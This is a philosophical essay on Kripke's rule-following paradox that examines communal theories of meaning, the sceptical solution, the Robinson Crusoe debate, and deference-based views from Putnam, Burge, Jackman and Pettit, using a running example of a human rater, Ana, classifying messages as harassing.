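Wright looks back on this position in *Kripke's Account of the Argument Against Private Language* (1984). His target in the book was objective meaning, the kind words would need if statements that nobody has investigated were already true or false, whatever an investigation might find. He had argued that neither a lone speaker nor, ultimately, the community can have objective meaning, but that communal practice allows a "thinner" notion of correctness. By 1984 he thought the book should have stressed more a difference that Wittgenstein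 saw between the community and the would-be speaker of a private language. Boghossian (1989) gathered from Wright's later work that Wright no longer held the communal view.

Wright's passage is about assent. Boghossian restates the view in terms of dispositions, so that a disposition is correct if it agrees with the actual dispositions of the community. He insists on "actual" because the theory is meant to help people who saw no way to sort Ana's good dispositions from her bad ones. They would face the same problem if they had to sort the community's good dispositions from its bad ones.

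A common complaint is that agreement is not truth, since all the members of a community could independently go wrong about a word. Boghossian accepts this, but he thinks it doesn't count against communal theorists, because they want to replace the ordinary notion of truth with a more modest one. He is willing to grant that this notion somewhat resembles truth, since we usually have some reason to accept a judgement that many people reach without colluding. His main objection is that the theory gives words the wrong extensions.

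### Mistakes that everybody makes

Kripke had already rejected the communal theory. On pages 110 to 112 of his book, he considers the view that the function we mean by "plus" is, by definition, the one whose values nearly everyone in the community would give as answers. He calls this a social version of the dispositional theory, open to at least some of the same criticisms as the original, and he denies that Wittgenstein held it. On Blackburn's reading of Kripke, the community is no more able than the individual to find a fact that fixes the meaning. Kripke holds that agreement licenses talk of meaning but does not constitute meaning.

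The objection from error also applies to the communal view. Boghossian returns to the speaker who mistakes a cow for a horse on a dark night. The communal theorist hopes that other people will correct her. But if the cow looks enough like a horse to fool her, it would also fool 17,000 people like her, because bad light and good disguises affect people with similar minds in similar ways. The community is therefore disposed to apply "horse" to horses and also to such cows on dark nights. Without a way to discount the second disposition, the theorist has to conclude that the word means *horse or cow*. Nearly every word has lookalikes of this kind, so nearly every word would mean something other than what we think it means.

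Other people's responses reveal the errors only Ana makes, such as her tired no to message 3, but not the errors they share with her. Suppose the whole pool worked ten-hour shifts. At midnight all ten raters might miss the abuse in the long thread, and the community would then have the same two conflicting dispositions as Ana.

Message 4 shows the problem. We want to say that the pool's unanimous "no" to the dialect insult is a mistake. The simple communal theory cannot count it as one, because it agrees with what everybody in the pool is currently disposed to say. The theorist might appeal to what they would say once informed, but this means ranking some of the community's dispositions above others, and the simple theory has no such ranking.

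Enlarging the community doesn't obviously help. People who speak the dialect would say yes when shown the insult, but if the community includes all English speakers, those who can't read it may far outnumber those who can. Letting people who don't understand the message abstain seems sensible, but it again discounts some actual dispositions, and it uses the notion of understanding to do so.

### A community is finite too

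Blackburn turns Kripke's finitude objection on the community. If the finiteness of Ana's dispositions leaves it open which function she means by "+", the finiteness of a community's dispositions must leave open which function the community means. A rival to addition for a whole community would be:

x ∗ y = x + y, if some member of the community has a disposition to add x and y

x ∗ y = 5, otherwise

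A community can do longer sums than Ana can. If she died partway through one, a colleague could finish it from her notes. But only finitely many people will ever live, and each can add only finitely many columns, so even with computers there is a limit to the sums a community can do. Every answer that anyone is disposed to give therefore fits both addition and this new function.

A communal theorist could use Blackburn's notion of extended dispositions and count among the community's dispositions the answer it would reach by repeating its procedures often enough. Blackburn thinks this is a good reply to the finitude objection. But Ana could repeat her own procedures in the same sense, so the reply gives the community no advantage over her.

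Blackburn also has a more general argument, in which he distinguishes the practice a community has shown so far from its overall practice, including all future applications. He imagines a "thoroughly Goodmanned" community, named after Nelson Goodman, the philosopher who invented "grue". Its members have all understood the same explanations and examples differently, but no case has yet come up that would reveal this. Suppose half the pool took its training to be about what senders want and the other half thought it was about how messages affect people, yet both halves have given the same verdicts on four thousand messages. What fact makes a real pool different from this one?

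A defender of dispositions can partly answer this. If the two halves would disagree about tomorrow's message, their dispositions already differ, even though their past verdicts do not. But this answer does not cover cases where the raters have no dispositions, and it depends on facts about individual raters. Blackburn compares the members of a community to the successive stages of one person's life. The original sceptic asked what makes Ana today faithful to the rule she followed yesterday, and a sceptic about communities can ask what makes her faithful to the rule her neighbour follows. If agreement between neighbours is enough to answer the second question, Blackburn sees no reason why agreement between Ana's past and present should not answer the first.

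Blackburn denies that agreement is itself the standard for judgement, as it would be for an orchestra whose members have no score and no memory of how the piece should go. A player in that orchestra who hits C sharp while most of the others are playing notes from the chord of C major is still wrong, because harmony with the others is the standard. But if everyone else suddenly began to say that 57 + 68 is 5, Blackburn would not be wrong to go on saying 125. Whether daffodils are yellow does not depend on other people either.

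The communal theorist can reply that the two numbers would still add up to 125 and that only the meaning of the sign "+" would have changed. This distinction is fair, and it applies to harassment too. If the pool began to call birthday greetings "harassing", the greetings would do no more harm than before. But the view still has the awkward result that, on the morning after everyone else changed, Ana's "125" would be the wrong answer to a question containing "+", even though she used the sign exactly as she had the day before.

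### Adding up ten people's dispositions

The communal formula mentions a shared disposition, but the ten raters are unanimous about only some messages, so a theorist needs a rule for deriving one extension from ten sets of dispositions. Suppose the word covers a message if a required share of the raters would say yes to it, and excludes the message if the same share would say no. If neither group is large enough, nothing settles whether the word covers the message. The table compares three possible shares. Messages 3 and 4 have two rows each because the verdicts depend on how the raters are placed.

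| Message | Yes–no | More than half | At least two-thirds | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Threat | 10–0 | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| 2. Joke | 1–9 | Excluded | Excluded | Unsettled |
| 3. Thread, Ana rested | 10–0 | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| 3. Thread, Ana tired | 9–1 | Covered | Covered | Unsettled |
| 4. Insult, not understood | 0–10 | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |
| 4. Insult, understood | 10–0 | Covered | Covered | Covered |
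| 5. Split message | 5–5 | Unsettled | Unsettled | Unsettled |

Requiring unanimity defeats the purpose of the theory. The theory was supposed to count Ana's yes to the joke as a mistake, but if the word excludes only what all ten members would reject, her yes is enough to leave the joke unsettled. No member could be wrong by the community's standard, because the community would have no standard for any case on which she dissented.

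Majority rule and the two-thirds rule both make her yes a mistake, and both leave message 5 open. They would differ if one of the five raters who said no to message 5 changed his mind, making the vote 6–4. The word would then cover the message under majority rule, but the two-thirds rule, which requires seven votes, would still leave it open. Majority rule also makes meaning sensitive to very small changes. If an eleventh rater joined the pool and said yes to message 5, that would change what all the others mean by "harassing", even if none of them changed how they use it.

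The view leaves message 5 unsettled, but that may not be a flaw. Most words have borderline cases, and perhaps this is one, in which case none of the ten raters is mistaken. A theorist who wants every case settled could say that a word covers a message if and only if more than half the raters would apply it. "Harassing" would then not cover message 5, because only five would apply it. But suppose the raters use "harmless" for every message they do not call harassing. Only five would call message 5 harmless, so by the same rule "harmless" does not cover it either.

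Counting votes can also produce contradictions. Suppose all ten raters accept that a message is harassing exactly when it is abusive and aimed at a particular person. Four of them think a new message is both, three think it is abusive but aimed at nobody, and three think it is aimed at someone but not abusive. The pool votes 7–3 that it is abusive, 7–3 that it is aimed at someone, and 6–4 that it is not harassing. Under majority rule, the message has both features that all ten regard as jointly sufficient for harassment, yet it is not harassing. People who study collective decisions call this the discursive dilemma. The two-thirds rule avoids the contradiction, but it leaves unsettled whether a message that meets both conditions is harassing.

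The theorist could let the pool vote only on the simpler words and derive the verdict on "harassing" from the definition. Then the message is harassing, even though most of the pool would deny it. Someone still has to decide which words are simple and what share of the votes is enough, and the raters' dispositions to use "harassing" do not seem to settle either question. If the pool votes on what share is enough, we already need a rule for counting that vote.

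### Who belongs to the community

Nine of the ten raters in the pool say no to the joke, and Ana says yes. Suppose most people in her town would also say yes. Her answer is then a mistake if her community is the pool, but if it is the town, her colleagues are mistaken. She belongs to both groups, and to the much larger group of English speakers.

The communal theory cannot define Ana's community as the people who mean the same as she does by "harassing", because it is supposed to explain what she means. It also cannot define the community as the people who apply the word as she does. Her colleagues would then drop out as soon as they disagreed with her about the joke. She would be left among people who agree with her and could no longer be wrong, so the communal theory would be no different from the individual one.

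So the theorist needs a test of membership that allows members to disagree. The test could be living in the same place or working for the same employer. These tests don't use the notion of meaning, but they have little to do with language. A British rater and an American rater may work together for years and use "football" for two different games. If we put them in one community and let the majority fix the meaning, the rater in the minority will be wrong to call his own sport "football". If we separate them because they mean different things by the word, the account is circular again, since it uses meaning to define the community.

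A better test of who belongs to Ana's community might follow the history of the word. Ana learned "harassing" from people who had learned it from others, and her community could be everyone linked to her by such a chain. This test allows for mistakes, since someone can use a word differently from how she was taught. But the British and American uses of "football" also go back to common ancestors, so the theorist still has to say when one community became two. One possible answer is that this happened when the word changed its meaning.

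The communal view faces another circularity, because it presupposes what counts as the same word. Lane argues that his objection to dispositional theories also rules out communal ones, since both take for granted what counts as repeating a sign. People pronounce the first syllable of "coupon" differently, and we treat this as one word. Yet "PRO-duce" and "pro-DUCE", which also differ only in sound, count for him as different signs. "Harassing" can also be stressed on the first or the second syllable. Before anyone can count the pool's verdicts, she has to treat the sounds ten people make as uses of one word, and on Lane's view that already requires a rule for what counts as the same.

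Even the requirement that people agree without colluding may cause trouble. If nine raters copied their verdicts from one colleague, we would not want to count nine votes. But Boghossian wonders whether a theorist can explain collusion without mentioning intentions, which a reduction cannot appeal to. Speaks defends a communitarian view but acknowledges that answering several questions could make it circular, including the question of what gives words in a public language their meaning. He aims only to show that a communitarian alternative is possible, and does not claim to have explained all meaning in other terms.

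A less ambitious version of the view would limit the damage. It would take for granted which noises are the same word and who talks to whom, and might still help explain why the word has one extension rather than another. But it would be a theory of meaning only for people who already share a language, so it would not answer Kripke's sceptic, who asks what makes sharing a language possible at all.

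### Favourable conditions, experts and time

The obvious way to deal with shared errors is to restore C and count only what members would say when they are rested, see clearly and understand the message. The community would then call the cow a cow, and "harassing" would apply to the insult in message 4. Boghossian thinks this removes the reason for mentioning the community. We were supposed to be able to use its actual dispositions without picking out the good ones, and if we have to pick out good dispositions anyway, we might as well use Ana's.

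He may be too quick here. Favourable conditions remove the mistakes that come from darkness, fatigue and ignorance, but Ana's yes to the joke comes from none of these. If it is a mistake, something else has to make it one, and that may be the no of nine other people in equally good conditions. So a theorist could use C to deal with errors that everyone shares and the vote to deal with one person's steady errors. This combined theory has a motivation that the individual theory lacks. But its defender must still specify C without circularity, and the privilege argument also applies to it.

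Another repair gives some members more weight. Most English speakers may be unable to tell an elm from a beech, and a vote among them could give "elm" an extension that contains both. If only botanists vote, the word covers only elms. But if an expert on elms is someone who applies "elm" correctly, we need the word's extension before we can identify the experts. We could pick them out by their diplomas instead, but then we would have to explain why diplomas matter to what a word means. It is even less clear who the experts on harassment would be. Lawyers know which messages are illegal, and people who receive many abusive messages know how such messages affect a person. The two groups might well disagree about the joke. A theorist could let speakers choose their own experts by deferring to them, but then the speakers' readiness to defer would do much to fix the meaning.

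Finally, the community could include its past and future members. This would deal with the morning on which everyone else starts to answer 5, since one generation's lapse would count for little against centuries of addition. It might also deal with message 4, if later raters learn the dialect. But speakers of Old English used the ancestor of "meat" for food in general, and if all their dispositions counted, the word might still apply to bread. A theorist who wants to exclude them because they meant something different needs to know already what they meant. She could exclude them because they lived too long ago, but nothing in anyone's dispositions fixes the cutoff date. Including later generations creates the same difficulty. If raters a century from now call the joke harassing, they may have discovered that Ana was right or begun to use the word for something else.

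## The view that agreement permits talk of meaning but does not constitute it

On Kripke's reading, Wittgenstein gave the community a smaller role than the communal theory does. Other people's agreement lets us say what Ana means, but it does not determine what she means, because nothing does. Philosophers call this position the sceptical solution, and many of them mistake it for a kind of communal dispositionalism. Miller (2020), in *What is the Sceptical Solution?*, finds this mistake in Claudine Verheggen and Paul Horwich, who both write as if Kripke thought that a word's meaning in the community determines what each member means by it. Kripke rejects any such theory, since the sceptic can also ask what makes it true that the community means one thing rather than another.

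According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Rule-Following and Intentionality*, Kripke only presents Wittgenstein's argument as it struck him, and endorses neither the sceptical argument nor the solution.

### The solution step by step

Kripke distinguishes two ways of answering the sceptic. A straight solution identifies a fact that makes it true that Ana means harassment by "harassing", and both dispositional theories attempt this. Someone who offers a sceptical solution concedes that no such fact exists but argues that we can go on talking about meaning without one. Kripke compares this with the philosopher David Hume's treatment of causation. Hume could find nothing in one billiard ball that compels another to move, but he did not conclude that people should stop talking about causes.

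The solution begins by accepting that no fact makes it true that Ana means harassment by "harassing". It seems to follow that nobody means anything by any word, a conclusion Kripke calls "insane and intolerable". Miller explains that this follows only if the sentence "Ana means harassment by 'harassing'" gets its meaning from the condition under which it would be true. That condition would never hold, so the sentence would be false. Kripke's Wittgenstein gives up this account of how sentences get their meaning.

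Kripke instead asks when people may assert a sentence and what use it is to them to assert it then. The circumstances in which they may assert it are its assertibility conditions, and for sentences about what someone means, these involve agreement. In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, Kripke writes that others may say that someone means addition by "+" if his answers agree with theirs in enough cases, especially the simple ones. When he is wrong, his answer must not often be bizarre, like 5 for 68 + 57, and he should still seem to be following the same procedure as everyone else.

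Kripke uses the example of a grocer to show how talk of meaning is useful. A customer hands the grocer a slip marked "five red apples", and the grocer recites the numerals up to five, handing over an apple at each. If we can say that he means five by "five", we can rely on him in future. Miller adds that one should be careful about lending money to somebody who means quaddition by "plus".

People can also withdraw a claim about what someone means. If the grocer began to hand over two apples for "five" and nine for "three", his customers would gradually lose their justification for saying that he meant five by "five", even if they discovered no hidden fact about him.

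### Ana's five verdicts

Five messages are a short record, so suppose that Ana and her colleagues also agreed on nearly all of the previous four thousand. Her colleagues may then say that she means harassment by "harassing", and none of her five verdicts gives them a reason to stop saying so.

Her yes to the threat matters a lot because it is a simple case. If she had steadily said no to plain threats, her colleagues would have been as puzzled as if she had answered 5 to 68 + 57. Her colleagues all disagree with her yes to the joke, but they can see how someone might find a mocking joke harassing. So they may say both that she means harassment by the word and that she is wrong about the joke. On Warren's version of the individual theory, they could not say both, because her steady yes would show that she meant something else.

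Ana's no to the long thread, given when she was tired, resembles a slip in a long sum, and she corrects it after a night's sleep. She agrees with everyone about the dialect insult, and for now all ten raters may say that it isn't harassing. Once somebody translates it, they may say that it is, and that they were all wrong before. The simple communal theory can't allow that they were wrong, because it makes their unanimous no correct. The pool has no settled response to message 5 for Ana to agree or disagree with, so her yes has little bearing on whether she means harassment.

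If she began to say yes to birthday greetings and no to threats, and could not be talked out of it, her colleagues would eventually stop saying that she meant harassment. Kripke does not say how many odd verdicts this would take. A communal dispositionalist needs a definite rule for getting from the community's verdicts to a meaning, but Kripke's Wittgenstein is only describing when people say that someone means something, and people have no definite rule for that.

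### Agreement does not make an answer correct

The two views are easy to confuse, perhaps because they involve the same ten people and the same verdicts. On the communal theory, Ana's yes to the joke is incorrect because her nine colleagues said no. On the sceptical solution, her colleagues may call her answer incorrect when all nine of them say no, but their agreement does not make it incorrect.

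Miller illustrates the difference with an example about rain. Water running down his window entitles him to say that it is raining, because rain causes the water. Here the assertion's truth condition explains why he may make it. If agreement worked the same way, a connection between Ana's agreement with her colleagues and some fact about what she means would entitle them to say that she means harassment. But the sceptical argument has ruled out such facts. Kripke instead justifies the practice by its usefulness.

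The term "assertibility conditions" adds to the confusion. Kripke introduces it with a reference to the British philosopher Michael Dummett, who used the idea to describe circumstances in which there is evidence that a sentence is true. Miller points out that Kripke's Wittgenstein cannot mean this, because he no longer thinks sentences about meaning have truth conditions that evidence could show to be met.

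The communal theory is meant to explain what makes Ana's yes wrong, if it is wrong. Kripke's Wittgenstein explains neither that nor why people agree as much as they do. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that our responding in similar ways is a brute empirical fact, and that any attempt to explain our agreement by a fact about meaning would bring the paradox back.

### Robinson Crusoe

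The Crusoe of this debate has been alone on his island since birth, so he never learned English or any other language from anybody. He makes marks and noises, and he is confident about how to go on using them. Miller sets out the assertibility conditions of four sentences about such a person, first alone and then in a community:

| Sentence | Crusoe alone | Crusoe in a community |
|---|---|---|
| "Crusoe means addition by '+'" | He is confident that he knows how to go on | He tends to give the answers that the community gives when it is confident how to go on |
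| "It seems to Crusoe that he means addition by '+'" | He is confident that he knows how to go on | He is confident that he knows how to go on |
| "125 is the correct answer to 68 + 57" | He is confidently inclined to answer 125 | The community is confidently inclined to answer 125 |
| "It seems to Crusoe that 125 is the correct answer" | He is confidently inclined to answer 125 | He is confidently inclined to answer 125 |

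While Crusoe is alone, no one is ever entitled to say that an answer seems right to him but is wrong. In a community, other people are entitled to say this when his inclinations clash with theirs. Kripke concludes that talk of rules and meaning has no real content when we apply it to one person considered in isolation.

This still allows that someone who lives alone may follow rules. Kripke denies only that we can say Crusoe follows a rule while we consider him in isolation. If we compare his answers with ours, we may say that he is adding, even though he will never meet us. Miller is not sure that this helps someone who has always been alone. If we imagined Crusoe as one of us, we could say that he followed rules, but that would not clearly show that he could follow them as he is.

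The conclusion about Crusoe is also Kripke's account of Wittgenstein's private language argument. A private language is one that only its speaker can understand, such as a code for recording sensations nobody else could know about. Philosophers had usually treated Wittgenstein's argument against such a language as a separate topic, but Kripke thinks it follows from the sceptical solution. If he is right, then so long as we consider Crusoe alone, the argument applies as much to his words for trees and rain, which any visitor might easily learn, as to words for secret sensations.

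Kripke's reading is far from standard. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Private Language* describes every reading of the argument as controversial, and reports that philosophers disagree about what Wittgenstein meant to conclude. They began arguing in 1954 about whether he thought language needs a community.

### Does the solution need a community?

Boghossian doubts that the sceptical solution can show that a solitary language is impossible. Kripke's Wittgenstein can only describe when people do talk about meaning, not when they ought to, because he has given up the truth conditions that might have settled this. So even if our own practice always refers to a community, it follows only that our language isn't solitary, since other speakers might have a different practice.

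Boghossian also questions whether our practice does always refer to a community. Applied to Ana, his counterexample is:

> We may assert that Ana means addition by "+" if she has so far answered most arithmetical questions with the sum.

This condition needs refining, for instance to give more weight to simple sums, but it mentions only Ana. A critic might object that it takes the meaning of "sum" for granted. Kripke answers a similar objection to his own use of "agreement" by saying that Wittgenstein has to describe our practice in our language, and Boghossian can say the same about "sum".

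A defender of Kripke might answer that whoever applies this condition has to work out the sums, and so compares Ana's answers with someone else's. But Ana could check yesterday's sums herself this morning and find that she had forgotten to carry a 1. An answer that seemed right to her yesterday would now seem wrong, with no other person involved. The defender can still say that her new verdict is only what seems right to her now, but one could equally say that the community's verdict is only what seems right to the community.

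Azzouni (2009), in *The Rule-Following Paradox and the Impossibility of Private Rule-Following*, defends Crusoe in another way. He accepts most of Kripke's case against dispositional theories, but he thinks there is a second sceptical solution, which keeps truth conditions and does not favour the community's standards over the individual's. He takes the paradox to show that some meaningful statements do not correspond to facts, whereas Kripke's Wittgenstein stops requiring any statement to correspond to facts. He argues that Kripke's conclusion about the community depends on replacing truth conditions with assertibility conditions, so anyone who keeps truth conditions can avoid it.

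Azzouni also thinks that Kripke's example makes the community look more necessary than it is. Kripke's adder deals only with numerals, but children learn numbers by counting things, so Azzouni's main case is someone counting objects. Suppose Crusoe sets aside coconuts to eat one a day for sixty days, and has none left on the fifty-eighth. He now has evidence of a mistake that doesn't depend on his own confidence. The sceptic will reply that the shortage doesn't show which rule he was trying to follow. Perhaps he "quounted" the coconuts correctly, and his mistake was to rely on quounting when planning his meals. The shortage therefore doesn't refute the sceptic, but it does make it harder to believe that whatever seems right to Crusoe is right.

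In *Considered in Isolation*, Arif Ahmed (2024) challenges Kripke more directly. He reads Kripke as a fictionalist, someone who thinks that all statements about meaning are false but that some are useful, and argues that nothing communal follows from this. A false statement about what somebody means may be useful even if the speaker, or the person it concerns, is considered in isolation. Crusoe might cut a notch in a post for each dry day and tell himself that a notch means a day without rain. This may help him plan his planting, whether or not any fact makes it true and whether or not anyone else ever sees the post. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Ahmed's chapter as an alternative to Kripke's own view, which is that once we mention agreement we have to give up a fully individualistic account of meaning.

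If Ahmed is right, the usefulness of talk about meaning does not show that meaning needs a community. Agreement matters to many uses of that talk, such as deciding whether to trust a grocer or whether to let Ana keep rating messages, but Kripke would need to show that it matters to all of them.

### Does the solution undermine itself?

The most serious objection is that nobody can coherently deny that there are facts about meaning. One way to set it out is:

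1. Whether a sentence is true depends partly on what it means.
2. No fact settles what any sentence means.
3. Therefore, no fact settles whether any sentence is true.

The conclusion applies to the second premise as well as to "Message 1 is a threat", so whoever asserts that premise seems to leave no fact that could make the assertion true. Baker and Hacker, in their 1984 book *Scepticism, Rules and Language*, call Kripke's position "conceptual nihilism" and say that it refutes itself. Wright also doubts that the sceptical solution is coherent.

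Part of the answer is the philosopher George Wilson's distinction between two conclusions. The basic sceptical conclusion is that no fact about a speaker constitutes her meaning something by a word. The radical one is that nobody ever means anything. Kripke himself calls the radical conclusion "self-defeating", and he offers the sceptical solution as a way to accept the basic conclusion without it. So Baker and Hacker need to show that accepting the basic conclusion commits him to the radical one.

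Kripke's Wittgenstein can also accept the third step of the argument. Philosophers who deny that there are moral facts usually keep ordinary truth conditions for sentences about tables and chairs, but he gives them up for every sentence. He then denies that an assertion needs a corresponding fact to be meaningful. On this view, in certain circumstances people may assert that message 1 is a threat, and it is useful that they do. The sceptic's own claim needs no more than this to be meaningful either.

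The philosopher Barry Stroud objected that if a sentence has no truth condition, we have nothing to assert when we use it. Miller replies that this objection assumes the theory of meaning that Kripke's Wittgenstein has rejected. He suggests that we can recognise when people are using a sentence to make an assertion before we know what it means, as a field linguist might. Its assertibility conditions are then the circumstances in which they tend to use it that way.

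Stroud also objected that agreement is too general to support any particular claim about meaning. Ana uses both "+" and "×" as everyone else does, so why may we say that she means plus by "+" rather than times? Miller answers by comparing her with the community as it is when it tends to assert "'+' means addition". In that case it answers 125 to 68 + 57, but if it tended to assert "'+' means times", it would answer 3,876.

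Miller's replies do not end the matter, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry he co-wrote takes the objection further. It argues that even a sentence that states no fact must have correct and incorrect uses. In its example, Glenn says "Let's write a fugue!" The sentence might be correct if Glenn plans to write a fugue, or it might be correct if he plans to write a fugue before a certain date or a novel after it. Something has to rule out the second possibility, and the same problem arises for "Ana means harassment by 'harassing'". Fictionalists face it too, because they need a standard by which some false statements about meaning are better than others.

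The best answer seems to be that Kripke's Wittgenstein is describing when people make statements about meaning and when they criticise each other for making them, not offering rules that make such statements correct. If someone asks which rule his description follows, he can again say that he has to give it in our language. This avoids an outright contradiction, but it means he cannot say that his description is true in the demanding sense that the sceptic attacked.

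His claim that there are no facts about meaning also fits poorly with ordinary practice. Most people would say it is a fact that Ana means harassment by "harassing", and his own account allows them to say so. Miller therefore thinks the solution works best as a form of quasi-realism, which tries to justify talking as if there were facts of some kind without first assuming that there are any. The sceptic would then be denying only a philosophical theory about what facts about meaning would have to be.

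Wilson goes further and says that there are facts about meaning, and that the sceptic refutes only the idea that speakers fix standards for their words in advance by attaching the words to properties. On his view, what we mean by a word is settled only over time. This removes the appearance of self-refutation, since sentences about meaning can be true. But Miller has argued that Wilson's facts are open to the same sceptical challenge as the ones they replace, and Michael Kremer has argued that the view risks becoming a form of subjectivism.

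## Views that rest meaning on deference and mutual correction

Ana's steady yes to the joke can hardly be a mistake on the individual theory, while on the communal theory it is a mistake just because nine people said no. Some philosophers avoid both results by giving the speaker and other people different roles. Other people may supply a standard that applies to the speaker because she accepts it, or they may alert her to possible errors without having the final say on what counts as one.

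### Elms and beeches

Berg took his example of a speaker who calls both elms and beeches "elm" from Putnam, who drew a different conclusion. Putnam admitted that his concept of an elm was exactly the same as his concept of a beech, but he held that his word "elm" still applied to elms and his word "beech" to beeches.

In *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975), Putnam argues against two assumptions he finds in traditional theories. One is that knowing what a word means is just being in a certain psychological state, and he counts dispositions among such states. The other is that a word's meaning determines its extension. Together they imply that a speaker's psychological state determines the extension of her words. Philosophers had also usually assumed that a person could have her psychological states even if no one else existed. Putnam calls this methodological solipsism, and the individual theory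 makes much the same assumption about the dispositions that fix meaning.

Someone might object that Putnam was in different states when he used "elm" and "beech", if only because the words sound different. He answers with an imaginary planet, Twin Earth, where people call beeches "elms" and elms "beeches". His double there is identical to him, molecule for molecule, but means beech when he says "elm". So what is in a speaker's head does not determine the word's extension. DeRosset points out in a handout on the argument that Putnam can conclude that it does not determine the meaning either only if he keeps the assumption that meaning determines extension.

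The difference between Putnam and his double comes from the people around them. Putnam (1973) proposed that every linguistic community has a division of linguistic labour, in which only some speakers know the criteria for applying at least some words, and everyone else's use of those words depends on structured cooperation with them. A couple can buy gold wedding rings without knowing how to test for gold, because a jeweller can do it for them. This arrangement gives no weight to the confusion of people who cannot tell elms from beeches, whereas a vote would.

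It is debatable whether someone who knows as little about elms as Putnam did can think about them. *The Significance of the Division of Linguistic Labor* traces Putnam's disagreement with Gareth Evans to a principle of discrimination, which Evans accepted and Putnam rejected. Roughly, the principle requires a thinker to be able to distinguish what she is thinking about from other things. Someone who accepts it can say that Putnam passed on the word "elm" without having a thought about elms in particular. But Ana can distinguish many harassing messages from harmless ones, so she doesn't depend on others for "harassing" in the way Putnam did for "elm".

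### The patient with arthritis

The American philosopher Tyler Burge extended the argument from words to thoughts in *Individualism and the Mental* (1979). The main character in his thought experiment also knows a good deal about the subject.

A man has had arthritis for years. He knows that it is in his wrists and fingers and that it makes joints stiff. He tells his doctor he is afraid it has spread to his thigh. The doctor explains that arthritis is an inflammation of the joints, so nobody can have it in the thigh. The man is surprised, but he gives up his belief and asks what else might be wrong with his leg.

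Burge then changes only the community, keeping the man's body, sensations and personal history up to the visit the same. In this imagined community, doctors and dictionaries use "arthritis" both for inflamed joints and for certain other complaints, including the one in the man's thigh, so the same sentence is true when he says it to his doctor.

Burge concludes that the man in the imagined community has no beliefs about arthritis. No one there has a word for it, since their word "arthritis" covers more than ours does. So when he says "I have arthritis in my thigh", he is expressing a different thought from the actual patient's, although the two men are the same internally.

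We can do the same with Ana by keeping her as she is and imagining that everyone else uses "harassing" for any message that mocks its recipient. Her yes to the joke would then be true, and by Burge's reasoning it would express a different belief from the one she actually has.

When his doctor corrects him, Burge's patient accepts that he was wrong about his thigh, rather than insisting that it has what he meant by "arthritis". This counts against a reply that a defender of the individual theory will probably make, which is that Burge has misdescribed the patient. On this reply, the man may always have had his own concept that covered both joints and thighs, and his only mistake was to think that "arthritis" was the usual word for it. In *Semantic Norms and Temporal Externalism*, Jackman (1996) sides with Burge and argues that attempts to explain such cases away rely on unrealistic assumptions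 about what people are doing when they defer to correction.

We would describe the patient's belief in the same way if he never went to the doctor, so the actual correction cannot matter. His disposition to accept correction may be what matters.

### Is deference one of the speaker's own dispositions?

If deference is a disposition, the individual theory might account for both Putnam's case and Burge's. Jackman develops a version of this idea. He distinguishes a speaker's applications of a word from her general beliefs about what it applies to, and notes that the two can conflict. Some people who called whales fish also believed that fish have gills, and they stopped calling whales fish. But faced with a modern chair that has no legs, most of us would sooner give up the belief that chairs have legs than stop calling it a chair. Jackman identifies a word's extension with the result of bringing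 the speaker's applications and beliefs into equilibrium.

She may never have put some of her beliefs into words. Most speakers, for example, take their language to be a shared practice that they can be mistaken about. Other people's use of a word therefore helps determine what a speaker means, because she implicitly takes it to do so. Jackman thinks the same holds for future use, since speakers also take their language to extend through time. He admits that a word may have several equilibria, or none. If Ana is equally certain that the joke is harassing and that she uses "harassing" as everybody else does, it is unclear which conviction she should give up.

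Jackman's proposal preserves part of the individual theory, since Ana's own attitudes explain why other people matter, but her dispositions no longer fix the extension by themselves. A driver who always keeps to the side of the road that other drivers use will drive on the left in London and on the right in Paris, with the same disposition in both cities. Similarly, Putnam and his double are both ready to follow their local botanists, who would correct them in opposite ways. Their readiness to follow whoever the experts are is a fact about each speaker alone, but it does not determine an extension. Being ready to follow these particular botanists comes closer, but that state involves other people, as does jealousy, Putnam's example of a state that requires someone else to exist.

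The individual theory would also lose one of its attractions, which is that replacing a rater's colleagues doesn't change what she means. If Ana were ready to defer to whoever sat next to her, and nine strangers with different habits replaced her colleagues overnight, the meaning of her word would change.

How Ana would respond to correction matters for message 2. Suppose someone tells her that the other nine said no to the joke, but tells her nothing new about the joke itself.

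| Ana's response | Whose use sets the standard | Her yes to the joke |
|---|---|---|
| "I've been misusing the word." | Her colleagues' | False |
| "I'll accept whatever a lawyer tells me." | Lawyers' | Depends on the lawyers |
| "I use the word in my own way." | Her own | True on Warren's conditions |
| "I'll change it, because I need this job." | Her response does not show this | Still open |

The last response shows that changing a verdict isn't always deference. To distinguish the two, a theorist has to say that Ana defers only if she changes her verdict because she thinks she has misapplied the word. But that thought has content, which a reductive theory cannot simply assume. The theorist also has to answer Guardo's question about privilege by explaining why Ana's disposition to back down should count for more than her disposition to say yes.

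Deference also has to stop somewhere. Putnam defers to botanists about elms, and botanists look at the trees. But the ten raters are split evenly about message 5, and if each would defer to the others, their deference doesn't settle the answer. Even where the chain ends with experts, deference explains how most of us can use a word whose meaning the experts have fixed, but not how they fixed it.

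### Discrepancies as signs of interference

Ana might instead reply, "No, you're all wrong about this joke." She thinks that she and her colleagues are answering the same question and that somebody has got it wrong, so she is neither deferring to them nor claiming a private use of the word. The Irish philosopher Philip Pettit built a theory of rules around this reaction in *The reality of rule-following* (1990).

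Pettit agrees with Kripke that a disposition is not enough for following a rule. In *Pettit's Wittgenstein*, he describes a pigeon that has learned to peck at pear-shaped boxes because each one brings it a seed. The pigeon is disposed to respond to pear shapes, but the disposition doesn't give it anything to aim at and possibly miss. He also imagines people who say "tigroo" when they see a certain kind of animal. If two of them disagree about an animal, they ignore the conflict. Each is then spotting tigroos privately and can never be wrong.

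To follow a rule, these people would have to treat the disagreement as a problem. Pettit's account begins with examples. The messages in Ana's training fit countless rules, including the one for "quarassing", but they gave her an inclination to go on in a particular way. Because of this inclination, the examples illustrate one rule for her and not the others. The inclination can still lead her astray, because the rule has to match only what it would prompt her to say under favourable conditions. In outline:

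A speaker follows the rule that fits how she is inclined to respond under favourable conditions. When responses differ, she takes this as a sign that something interfered, and she discounts the responses she traces to the interference. Conditions are favourable if they survive this practice.

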